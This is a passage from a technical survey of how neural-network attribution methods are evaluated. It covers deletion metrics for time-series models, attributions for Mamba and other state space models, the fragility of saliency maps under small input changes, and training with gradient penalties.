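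Here $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the series without the $k$ values that have the largest absolute scores, and $F$ is the vector of class probabilities. If we use the output in place of $F$ in the example with four contributions, the perfect ranking now gets 8 after two removals and the poor one gets 2.

Jang and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to a one-layer GRU that predicts death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care data with 32 features, from the MIMIC-III database. They removed values by setting them to zero. The first column below covers the first 50 removals, about 3% of the values. The other columns show the share of predictions that stayed the same and the comprehensiveness when they removed 20% of the values at once.

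| Method | CPD | Predictions unchanged | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 97.5% | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 97.4% | 0.001 |
| GradSHAP | 0.327 | 97.5% | 0.006 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 93.2% | 0.234 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.142 | 97.4% | 0.000 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 98.7% | −0.009 |
| FIT | 0.015 | 99.1% | 0.000 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 92.1% | 0.127 |

GradSHAP averages gradients at random points between baseline inputs and the actual input. Extrmask and ContraLSP learn a mask that marks which values to replace, and TimeX++ trains a second network to produce the explanation. ContraLSP ranks near the top on the old measures and last on the new one.

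The most direct evidence for the cancellation argument comes from a test that uses no new metric. Jang and colleagues removed the top 10% of values from the same network's inputs, using the same integrated gradients scores but ranking them in two ways. When they ranked values by the absolute size of their scores, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same. When they kept the signs, so that the removed values all pushed in one direction, only 85.5% did, well below Extrmask's 93.0%.

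The old measures are still useful to a doctor who wants to know which readings together keep a risk estimate high. Extrmask finds such sets of readings, and removing the fifth it scored highest lowered the network's confidence by 0.234. A method scores well on CPD, by contrast, if it finds every reading the network reacts to, in either direction. Jang and colleagues think the mask methods score poorly on CPD because they give no importance to readings that oppose the prediction. Learned masks may also push many scores close to 0 or 1, which would leave the order of the first 50 removals largely to chance.

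CPD has its own weaknesses. It adds up every change in the prediction, including erratic responses to a half-erased series. The order of removal can also inflate it, and Jang and colleagues warn against using the signs of the scores to alternate positive and negative values. For example, suppose a probability $\sigma(z)$ starts at $z = 0$, with two values that each contribute 2 to $z$ and two that each contribute −2. Removing both positive values first lowers $z$ to −4, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, and the probability changes by a total of 0.96 over the four removals. Alternating the signs keeps $z$ between −2 and 0, where the curve is steeper, and the total rises to 1.52.

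### Keeping segments of the series intact

TIMING, the method that came first, is a variant of integrated gradients. The usual path with a baseline of zeros shrinks the whole series at once. Every value keeps its proportion to its neighbours, so the path never includes a case in which one part of the series is missing and the rest is intact, and the shrunken series may be unlike any real one. TIMING holds part of the series at its actual values. If the mask $M$ contains a 1 for each value that moves and a 0 for each value that stays, the points on the path are

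$$\alpha\,(M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The values that stay form random segments, by default 50 of them, each within one feature and 10 to 48 steps long. The method draws new segments at each point on the path, so it needs about as many gradients as ordinary integrated gradients. A value's score is its size times the average gradient over the points at which it was moving.

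The scores no longer add up to the change in output. In the earlier example of two redundant inputs, $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, suppose each input stays fixed half the time, independently of the other. When both move, each scores 0.5. When one stays at 1, the output stays at its maximum, so the other scores 0. Averaged over the cases where it moves, each input scores 0.25, so the scores total 0.5 although the output changes by 1.

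On the mortality data, TIMING's CPD score is only slightly higher than that of integrated gradients (0.366 against 0.342, each with a standard error of 0.021). Holding random single values fixed instead of segments gives up to 0.354, so the segments contribute about half of the improvement. When Jang and colleagues replaced deleted values with averages instead of zeros, the lead shrank to 0.177 against 0.172. On simulated sensor data from boilers, however, TIMING scored 1.578, about twice the 0.752 of integrated gradients.

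Besides the GRU, Jang and colleagues tested a convolutional network and a Transformer on the mortality data. Integrated gradients and TIMING had the highest CPD on both. The measures contradicted each other most on the convolutional network. Removing ContraLSP's top 20% left only 58.3% of predictions unchanged, compared with 90.5% for integrated gradients, yet ContraLSP's CPD was 0.132, compared with 0.925 for integrated gradients. They did not test an LSTM or a state space model.

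CPD also conflicts with the answer keys of artificial data, as the deletion test did in Baer and colleagues' experiments. On a simulated series in which a hidden state determines which feature sets the label, ContraLSP recovered the marked inputs better than TIMING but had a lower CPD (0.158 against 0.208). *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (August 2026) still reported that a version of TimeX++ was the most precise at locating marked inputs.

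### What remains of the case against gradients

Earlier work rated gradient methods poorly on time series. The signed-order experiment suggests that the metric explains much of this, at least for integrated gradients. The ratings also depend on which methods are compared. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency on three tasks from the hospital database MIMIC-IV. It tested a recurrent network called StageNet, StageNet with an added attention layer, and a Transformer. Integrated gradients and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) beat random scores in all nine combinations of model and task, DeepLIFT in eight and KernelSHAP in seven. The comparison did not include learned masks, which performed best on the old measures in the mortality test.

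In the 2020 synthetic benchmark, deleting inputs by any method's scores hurt an LSTM's performance hardly more than deleting them at random. Cancellation is a weaker explanation for this result, because when the label depended on the values in the planted box, most of those values pushed towards the same class.

The good results also come mainly from gradients averaged along a path. The comparison in Jang and colleagues includes neither the plain gradient nor gradient times input, so it can't support either. Fan and colleagues provide one piece of indirect evidence for gradient times input. They tested GIM, which corrects gradients for effects specific to attention and is practically the same as gradient times input on a network without attention. GIM came first only on StageNet, the one model without attention, and beat integrated gradients in one of the nine combinations. This evidence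 is weak, but it fits the controlled tests, in which gradient times input did well when the network behaved almost linearly.

### Selective state space models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two kinds of gradient directly on Mamba models. They deleted words or image patches from both ends of each ranking and measured the area between the resulting curves for the logit, the class score before it is converted to a probability. A random ranking scores zero, and a negative score means that deleting the supposedly unimportant inputs lowered the logit more than deleting the supposedly important ones. The table gives results for two sizes of Mamba (130 million and 2.8 billion parameters) that identify a medical occupation from a short biography, and for Vim-S, a vision model that classifies photographs.

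| Method | Biographies, 130M | Biographies, 2.8B | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.044 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | 0.200 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.661 | −1.908 | 0.209 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.296 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| MambaAttr | 3.126 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 3.906 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

Gradient times input is close to useless here, and averaging along a path makes a large difference. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues blame noise in the gradients for the poor scores, but noise alone would bring a score to about zero. Scores well below zero, such as SmoothGrad's −4.228 for the largest model on recognising emotions in tweets, indicate that the rankings are partly reversed.

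MambaLRP, which changes the backward pass at three places, clearly beats all of them. Most of its advantage comes from treating the coefficients of the state update as constants. Without this change, the score on photographs falls from 4.715 to 0.144, whereas removing the correction for the doubling at the gate lowers it only to 4.022.

MambaAttr expresses the state update as a table of weights between every pair of positions, like a Transformer's attention matrix, and combines this table with gradients. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024) added Mamba's gate, convolution and activation functions to the table and derived similar tables for RWKV and Griffin, two other language models with recurrent layers. They describe the resulting attributions as competitive with those for Transformers.

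### Video: frames and patches

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, October 2026) tested VideoMamba, which passes the patches of a video clip through a state space model in both directions. Its method, also called READ, unrolls the recurrence at the position from which the classifier takes its input. As with the LSTM's memory cell, fixing the coefficients makes the state at that position an exact sum, with one term per patch. The method needs no backward pass, but the final attribution is approximate because READ projects each term onto the direction that raises the class score.

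The score was the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. For ranking whole frames with the mid-sized model, READ scored higher than MambaLRP on instructional videos from the COIN dataset (0.298 against 0.253), about the same on Kinetics-400 (0.144 against 0.139) and lower on Something-Something v2 (0.154 against 0.184). For ranking patches within a frame, MambaLRP scored higher on all three datasets, for example 0.536 against 0.433 on Kinetics-400. Integrated gradients with 16 steps scored lower than both methods throughout, with 0.074 for frames and 0.236 for patches on Kinetics-400.

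MambaLRP gave its highest score to the first frame in 67% of Kinetics-400 clips, READ in 28% and integrated gradients in 15%, where chance would give 6%. The backward pass through the clip reaches the first frame last, just before the position that the classifier uses, so that frame's contribution has shrunk least. Trędowicz and colleagues treat the preference for the first frame as a bias, and they found that MambaLRP favours early frames even in clips of pure noise. But if the network's memory fades, the first frame may really have more influence. The deletion scores on Kinetics-400 are nearly equal, so they give little reason to think that MambaLRP overrates the first frame.

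One check by Trędowicz and colleagues is relevant to every method that holds gates fixed. They ran one clip (B) through the network with the final multiplicative gates frozen at their values from another clip (A). The network then predicted A's class for 88% of pairs on Something-Something v2 and 92% on Kinetics-400. When they froze the coefficients of the state update instead, it predicted A's class for at most 2% of pairs. They take this as support for READ, which keeps the gate as a multiplier. However, READ could miss the inputs that set the gate, as the signal-only rule for LSTMs missed the money bag.

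### Exact totals that fail to predict interventions

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, published in November, extended DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier that scans each picture in four directions. Like integrated gradients, their method explains the difference between the logit for the image and the logit for a reference image. Where two changing quantities multiply, it splits the joint effect equally between them. On 1,000 held-out photographs, with deleted pixels replaced by the mean colour, the smaller VMamba model gave these areas between the deletion curves:

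| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients, mean-colour baseline | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.36 |
| Integrated gradients, four noise baselines | 2.54 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 |

The lead over MambaLRP depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. With blurred pixels instead of the mean colour, the lead nearly disappeared on the smaller model, and the two methods were statistically equivalent on the larger one.

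Changing the baseline for integrated gradients changed the score sixfold, and the baseline that matched the replacement colour did worse. Averaging over four noise images can't fully explain the difference, because a single blurred baseline scored 2.11 on a separate set of photographs, where the mean colour scored 0.32. A poor result for integrated gradients may therefore apply only to the baseline used. Kakati and Puhan also rank pixels by absolute score, so they delete pixels that count for and against the class together, and the effects can cancel. This handicaps any method whose largest scores have mixed signs.

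MambaLIFT's scores add up to the logit difference with a typical relative error of about one part in ten million. But Kakati and Puhan show that an exact total does little to establish that the individual scores are right. When they changed the reference from the mean colour to black, the total stayed exact, but the new map's ranking had a correlation of only 0.11 with the first map's. The totals also stayed correct when they deliberately put a wrong derivative in their software.

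Kakati and Puhan then tested whether the scores predict the effects of interventions. MambaLIFT assigns part of each logit difference to internal mechanisms, such as the state's memory of earlier positions or the coefficients that select what enters the state. They reset one mechanism at a time to its value for the noise references and recorded the change in the logit. Across images and layers, the rank correlation between a mechanism's score and the effect of resetting it was −0.11 for memory, −0.09 for selection and 0.29 for the content entering the state. On 250 images, the method attributed 30% of the logit difference to memory, but blocking memory throughout the network raised the logit by an average of 29% of that difference.

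The scores failed because the changes were large. When the reference was almost identical to the image and the special rule for convolutions was off, scores and effects agreed to within 0.14%. With larger differences, the mechanisms interact. An attribution has to divide each interaction among them, but resetting one mechanism can remove the whole interaction. Some of the mismatch may also come from the intervention, since a state that combines the memory of a noise image with the content of a photograph is as far outside the network's training conditions as a half-erased series.

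## Experiments that change the explanation but not the prediction

Deletion tests measure changes in the prediction. Researchers can also look for small changes to the input that leave the predicted label the same, and measure how much the attribution changes. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a doctor using a network that labels a pathology image as a malignant tumour, with a heat map that marks one part of the image. The doctor might examine that part more closely, or look for the same feature in other patients. Both steps would be hard to justify if a second image, which looks identical and gets the same label, had a heat map that marked a different part.

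Ghorbani and colleagues measure fragility as the largest change in the attribution that a small change $\delta$ to the input can cause:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\bigl(A(x),\,A(x+\delta)\bigr)\quad\text{with}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } i \quad\text{and the same predicted label.}$$

$A(x)$ is the attribution, $\varepsilon$ is the most that any single input value may change, and $D$ measures the difference between two attributions. $D$ can be based on Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the two attributions rank all the pixels, or on the overlap between the $k$ highest-scored pixels before and after the change. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each attribution map by its total before comparing them, so a map that only gets brighter or darker counts as unchanged.

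### Images

The experiments used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network with no recurrence. They tested three attribution methods: the saliency map, integrated gradients with 100 points on the path, and DeepLIFT. The control moved every pixel value up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random. A step-by-step search then looked for changes that would disrupt the attribution map more, either by lowering the scores of the top pixels or by shifting the map's centre of mass.

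Even the random control changed the maps visibly. At $\varepsilon = 8$, evidently on the usual scale from 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, for all three methods. (Two unrelated maps would overlap by about 2%, because 1,000 pixels are about 2% of an image.) The designed changes lowered both the overlap and the rank correlation much further, and altered the maps considerably even at $\varepsilon = 2$. In one example, the new map highlighted a cloud above a truck, while the label remained "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, but its maps changed too.

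Ghorbani and colleagues ran a similar experiment on influence functions, which score training examples, rather than pixels, by their effect on a prediction. Random changes with $\varepsilon$ of about 10 lowered the rank correlation with the original scores to 0.8. Designed changes with $\varepsilon = 8$ lowered it to roughly zero, and only two of the original top five training examples stayed in the top five.

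The overlap of the top 1,000 pixels is a strict measure. If every bright pixel in a grainy map moved one place to the left, the overlap could fall to zero, though a viewer would see the same picture. Ghorbani and colleagues observed that random changes altered small patches within the maps without substantially changing their overall shape. This is a good reason not to interpret individual pixels, but only the designed changes moved the highlighted region to a different object.

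Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that the new map can even be chosen in advance. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until its map resembled the map for a picture of a cat. They did this for 100 images with each of six attribution methods, including the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP. The network was VGG-16, which is also convolutional, and three other convolutional networks gave comparable results. They also kept the network's whole output nearly constant, not just the label. The median change was about 0.001, so lower confidence did not cause the maps to change.

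### Curvature

A gradient map changes when the slopes change. For a small step $\delta$,

$$\nabla F(x+\delta)-\nabla F(x)\approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model $H$ is zero and the map is the same everywhere, so fragility requires some curvature.

Ghorbani and colleagues also blame the fragility on the large number of inputs. They consider a single unit, $F(x) = g(w\cdot x)$. When the input changes by $\delta$, the relative change in every slope is $w\cdot\delta$ times $g''/g'$. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and its $d$ entries are equal in size. Random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ mostly cancel, so $w\cdot\delta$ is typically about $\varepsilon$. If each change is designed to have the same sign as the matching weight, $w\cdot\delta$ is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, which makes the designed change almost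 390 times as effective as a random one. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs with 3,072 values each, the factor is 55. They did find the maps on CIFAR-10 to be more stable, but they used a different network there, so the number of inputs may not be the only cause.

This calculation helps to explain why designed changes do so much more than random ones, but it doesn't explain why the ranking of the pixels changes. The gradient of a single unit is always a multiple of $w$. All the scores grow or shrink together, and after division by the total the map stays exactly the same. The ranking can change only if the gradient changes direction, as in a smooth maximum:

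$$F(x_1,x_2)=\frac{1}{500}\log\bigl(e^{500x_1}+e^{500x_2}\bigr).$$

The output is close to the larger of the two inputs, and the two slopes always add up to 1. Moving from $(0.01, 0)$ to $(0, 0.01)$ changes each input by 0.01 and swaps the slopes, but the output is the same at both points. The table also shows how much the output changes when one input is raised by 0.01 or by 1.

| Point | Output | Slopes for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Effect of adding 0.01 to $x_1$, to $x_2$ | Effect of adding 1 to $x_1$, to $x_2$ |
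|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.01,\ 0)$ | 0.0100 | 0.993, 0.007 | 0.0100, 0.0014 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| $(0,\ 0.01)$ | 0.0100 | 0.007, 0.993 | 0.0014, 0.0100 | 0.99, 1.00 |

Both maps are correct for small steps. But if the data range from 0 to 1, the two inputs have nearly the same effect over that range, and neither map shows this. The Hessian is also a poor guide here because it is local too. At $(0.01, 0)$ it predicts that each slope will change by 0.07, but the actual change is 0.99 because most of the curvature lies further along the path, where the two inputs are equal.

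Dombrowski and colleagues derived a limit that covers finite steps. Take all the inputs for which the network gives the same output. They form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. If a short move along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be sharply curved. Let $n$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two points $p$ and $q$ on the same surface,

$$\lVert n(p)-n(q)\rVert\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q)\;\le\;\beta C\,d(p,q).$$

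Here $d(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest path within the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood. $C$ is a constant that depends on the weights. The theorem assumes that the gradient stays away from zero, that the relevant part of the surface is connected, and that the network uses softplus units,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\bigl(1+e^{\beta z}\bigr),$$

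which are ReLUs with a rounded corner. The larger $\beta$ is, the sharper the corner.

The smooth maximum is a network of this kind, since it equals $x_2 + \mathrm{softplus}_{500}(x_1-x_2)$. Its strongest curvature is $\beta/\sqrt2$, or about 354. The path along the surface between the two points is 0.018 long, compared with 0.014 for the straight line. The first bound is therefore 6.3, which is too loose to be useful because two unit vectors can differ by at most 2. The unit gradients actually differ by 1.40. With $\beta = 10$, the slopes are 0.525 and 0.475 at one point and the reverse at the other. The bound is then 0.1000, and the actual difference is 0.0998.

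A low bound guarantees that the map is stable, but the map may also be stable when the bound is high. In deep networks the second bound may be far too high, because it is calculated from products of the weights' sizes across the layers.

### Smoothing the explanation

The bound suggests a remedy that does not change the predictions. Dombrowski and colleagues computed the explanation on a copy of the network that used softplus units with $\beta$ around 1 instead of ReLUs. As they lowered $\beta$, the maps of altered images became more like the original maps. The smoothed maps were also much harder to manipulate, even when the search for image alterations targeted them directly.

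SmoothGrad has a similar effect. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a one-layer network, the softplus copy gives the same result as averaging the ReLU network's gradient over a particular kind of noise. The copy needs one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) found that, on most measures, gradients averaged over noise were harder to alter than saliency maps and integrated gradients, especially on ImageNet.

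However, the smoothed copy is a different function. At $(0.01, 0)$, the smooth maximum with $\beta = 10$ gives an output of 0.074 instead of 0.010. Its nearly even split between the two inputs is wrong for a step of 0.01 in the original function, but about right for a step of 1.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method on image networks but had the lowest fidelity, measured by how well the scores predict the effects of removing sets of pixels. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable but had higher fidelity. They ask whether stability and fidelity trade off against each other. At the extreme they must, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but useless.

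Sarpong and Commey describe a more specific conflict between fidelity to the function at one point and average fidelity over a neighbourhood. They cite a result that smoothing makes an attribution more stable and, under certain conditions, no worse at predicting how the output changes across the neighbourhood. Whether smoothing harms an explanation therefore depends on the size of the changes the user wants it to describe.

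### Text classifiers, including LSTMs

Gradient explanations of recurrent networks can be fragile too, although the image experiments didn't test such networks. In the earlier example of a stored bit, $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1}+x_t)$, let the label be the sign of the eleventh state, and let all inputs after the first be zero. If the first input is 0.000001, the final state is 0.06, and its slope is about 58,800 with respect to the first input and 1.0 with respect to the eleventh. If the first input is 0.025, the final state is 0.995, and its slope is below $10^{-8}$ for the first input and equal to 0.010 for the eleventh. The label is positive in both cases, but the ranking of the two inputs by slope is reversed.

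Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) report the main experiment on trained recurrent networks in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*. They trained an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention layer, a convolutional network and Transformers such as BERT on each of five datasets: news items sorted by topic, two sets of film reviews, Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, and a collection of reliable and unreliable news articles. The LSTM's accuracy ranged from 54.8% on Yelp, where it chose among five possible star ratings, to 99.6% on the reliable and unreliable news articles.

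Words can't change by a tiny amount, so Ivankay and colleagues replaced them with synonyms. They replaced at most 40% of the words, kept the part of speech the same and left common function words alone. Among the replacements that preserved the predicted label, they picked those that most reduced the correlation between the old and new attribution scores. As a control, they replaced randomly chosen words with random synonyms under the same restrictions.

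The chosen synonyms lowered the correlation significantly more than the random ones on all datasets, for all networks and attribution methods. For saliency maps and integrated gradients, no type of network, including the LSTMs and Transformers, was significantly more robust than the others. Only the Transformers' own attention weights, a different kind of explanation, seemed more stable.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence. The LSTM for news topics had 8 hidden units and about 11,000 trained parameters, while BERT had 109 million. The networks also used different word vectors. The same results could occur if recurrence made maps more fragile but the LSTM's small size made them less fragile.

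Ivankay and colleagues also randomised one part of the search at a time. In the two cases they plot, an LSTM with integrated gradients and an LSTM with attention weights, the choice of which words to replace mattered little. Choosing the best synonyms for random words worked almost as well as the full search, while choosing random synonyms for the most sensitive words did only slightly better than the control. They also tested substitutions found for one network on other networks. These changed the maps less than substitutions made for the network itself but more than random ones, in some cases, with a tenth of the words replaced, by about 0.4 in correlation. This suggests that part of the effect comes from the altered text rather than the curvature of a particular network.

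Some of the altered texts differ in meaning from the originals. In a news item about Romania's offer of a base to the US military, the substitutions changed "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton". The network's confidence in the correct topic only fell from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the maps for the original and altered texts was −0.07. A different name can reasonably affect how a network processes the text, so a changed map is hardly a fault here.

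In a follow-up, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, criticised the earlier definition because it ignored how much the text had changed. They divided the change in the attribution by the change in the text:

$$k=\max_{\tilde s}\frac{\text{distance between the attributions of } s \text{ and } \tilde s}{\text{distance between the texts } s \text{ and } \tilde s}.$$

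As before, the altered text $\tilde s$ must keep the label. For a news item about Intel, the old search lowered the correlation between the maps to 0.28 and the new search lowered it to 0.27. The old search produced clumsy phrases such as "a dies that summing support". The new one used a language model to propose words that fit the context, and it produced a more natural sentence. The ratio was 4 for the clumsy version and 20 for the natural one. Over the whole range of substitution rates, the new search raised the ratio by roughly 30% to 150% for almost all combinations of network, method and dataset. Clumsy wording was therefore not the only reason the maps changed.

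A model's developer can also deliberately make its gradients misleading. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed that a text model altered in this way can still make almost the same predictions as the original. The two models' predictions matched 99% of the time on sentiment classification and 98% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Integrated gradients was the most resilient to this manipulation of the three attribution methods tested. Testing a model's predictions therefore does little to verify its gradients, as with the two forecasters that agree on all the data.

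### A faulty method or an unstable network?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the new saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at the new input, and that the difference between the maps comes from the network rather than from a flaw in the attribution methods.

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object to the fragility experiments because a network may reach the same label in a different way, and a faithful explanation then has to change. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the computation stayed the same, because two unrelated computations would agree half the time in a task with two equally likely classes.

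To test the idea, Ju and colleagues needed a model whose explanation was known without any attribution method. They trained a text classifier in which the first part selects some of the words and the second predicts from those words alone. For short film reviews, the first part selected 20% of the words. They then searched for synonym substitutions that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. When they replaced a tenth of the words, 31.8% of the reviews had an altered version whose selection shared no words with the original one. When they replaced a fifth, the share was 50.5%. They counted a synonym as the same word as the one it replaced, so the substitutions alone don't account for the lack of overlap.

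An attribution that stayed the same for such a pair of sentences would be wrong. But the experiment probably overstates how common such pairs are. The model selects only four words from a twenty-word review, and it is easy to replace all four. An ordinary LSTM processes every word and may change its behaviour more gradually.

Requiring similar outputs as well as the same label reduces the problem. This would exclude the pair in the stored-bit example, whose labels were the same but whose final states were 0.06 and 0.995. Dombrowski and colleagues imposed such a condition on their images. But the smooth maximum has exactly the same output at both points, even though a different input determines it at each. No condition on the output alone can guarantee that the network has computed it in the same way.

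Kiourti and colleagues try to separate an attribution method's weaknesses from the network's. They average the change in attribution over nearby images whose score for the predicted class differs by no more than a set amount. They trained a good and a poor network on each of three image datasets. An older measure, which takes the largest change among nearby images in the dataset, ranked the attribution methods differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, for instance, integrated gradients came last for the good network (83.9% accuracy) and fourth for the poor one (56.9%). The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

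A consistent order is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the measure isolates the effect of the attribution method. The measure uses plain distances between scores, so a method that produces smaller scores will look more stable unless someone rescales them first. The condition on the output is also loose. In the examples, the class score could change by up to 5, enough to multiply the odds of the predicted class by almost 150 if the other scores stay the same.

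Defending each map as correct at its own input limits its use, because few people want to know about one exact array of pixel values or one exact series of measurements. A doctor who looks for the same feature in other patients is relying on a claim about similar images. A map that changes completely when the image is altered invisibly can't support that claim, even if it accurately describes the slope at one point.

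To help locate the problem, one could change the same inputs by the same finite amounts in the original and altered series and compare the effects on the output. If the effects agree although the maps differ, as they do for a step of 1 in the smooth maximum, the network responds consistently to changes of that size and the gradient does not show this. If the effects also differ, as they do for a step of 0.01, the network responds differently to the two series. None of the experiments described here includes this comparison.

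### Ordinary noise

The worst case matters most when someone has a reason to mislead. Ghorbani and colleagues mention medical and financial decisions, in which an adversary could slightly alter an input to draw attention away from the features that matter. Noise in a heart-rate monitor isn't chosen to mislead, so the monitor's user needs to know how much the map changes under typical measurement error.

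The two can be very different even in the smooth maximum. At $(0.01, 0)$, the ranking reverses if $x_1$ falls and $x_2$ rises by just over 0.005 each. Independent random errors reverse it in about one in 5,000 readings if their standard deviation is 0.002, and in 24% of readings if it is 0.01. Users can estimate this rate for their own network by adding noise of the size of the sensor's error to the series many times, computing the attribution for each copy, and counting how often the top inputs change.

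Researchers should also record how often the label changes. Kiourti and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels of an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. At that level, a fragility test that keeps only the copies with the original label would discard most of them, and the remaining ones might not be typical.

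There is little evidence on ordinary changes for recurrent networks. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) added features of pure noise to real series, swapped the positions of informative and noise features, and checked whether the high attribution scores moved with the information. Often they did not, but the LSTM's explanations were fairly consistent on all datasets but one. They were not very accurate, however. With integrated gradients, the recall of the informative inputs was between 0.13 and 0.46 on five of the datasets. This test is also quite different from a small disturbance, since a feature that moves to a new position is multiplied by different input weights.

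Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* that a time series classifier can be wrong while its explanation remains stable and plausible, so the prediction itself still needs to be checked.

Curvature seems to matter for ordinary changes as well as for the worst case. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) compared the top-ranked features before and after developers updated a model on somewhat different data. The rankings changed less when the model had lower curvature or when training had penalised large weights more strongly. SmoothGrad's rankings were more stable overall. Developers can also train a network for smoother gradients or more stable attributions. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) notes that such training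 doesn't guarantee a stable map for every small input change that preserves the label, and looks instead for an upper limit on how much the map can change.

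## Training experiments: penalising gradients so that a model is right for the right reasons

If an explanation reveals a fault in a network, one response is to train the network differently. In a well-known case, a model learned that pneumonia patients who also had asthma were at lower risk, because those in the training data had received more intensive care. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) cite this case in *Right for the Right Reasons* to motivate a method that trains a network to give the right answers while penalising large gradients with respect to inputs it shouldn't use. This kind of penalty is called gradient regularisation.

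### The loss and the mask

Let $y_{nk}$ be 1 if training example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, let $\hat y_{nk}$ be the network's probability for that class, and let $\theta$ be the weights. The loss is

$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which rewards right answers, and the last keeps the weights small. The new middle term penalises gradients for inputs marked as irrelevant. The annotation mask $A$ has a 1 wherever an expert has marked input $d$ as irrelevant in example $n$, and a 0 everywhere else. An expert can mark different inputs in different examples and leave most examples unmarked. The term disappears if the mask is all zeros and penalises every gradient if it is all ones.

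Ross and colleagues chose to penalise large gradients for irrelevant inputs rather than reward them for relevant ones, because a relevant input should often have a small gradient, namely when the example is far from the boundary between classes. Nobody knows in advance how large a relevant input's gradient should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant input is zero.

"Right for the Right Reasons" penalises the gradient of the summed log probabilities because this worked best in practice. The two-class case suggests why. The slope of a probability $p$ nearly vanishes when the prediction is confident, so training could lower a penalty on it just by making the network more confident. The slope of $\log p+\log(1-p)$ is $1-2p$ times the slope of the log odds, and at $p=0.99$ this factor is still −0.98. The factor is zero at $p=0.5$, so the penalty vanishes there, but a trained classifier should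 leave few training examples at that point.

The strength $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose. If the validation data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data, validation accuracy can't show whether the penalty is strong enough. Ross and colleagues recommend making the first two terms roughly equal in size, and usually set $\lambda_1$ to 1,000 to achieve this.

### Three planted shortcuts

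The networks were all small and feed-forward, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. The first task used images of 5 by 5 coloured pixels with two classes. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could therefore classify perfectly by either rule, but with ordinary training it always learned the corner rule. When the mask penalised gradients at the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included annotated examples, 50 were enough (0.2%).

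The mask also reduced the amount of data needed. With everything but the corners masked, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask.

For Iris-Cancer, they joined 30 measurements of each tumour to four measurements of an iris flower, matched so that the species of flower also revealed the diagnosis. The network averaged 92% accuracy on test data, but only 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. After training with those four inputs masked, accuracy was almost exactly the same with and without them. (Since the mask was the same for every example, deleting four columns would have done as well.)

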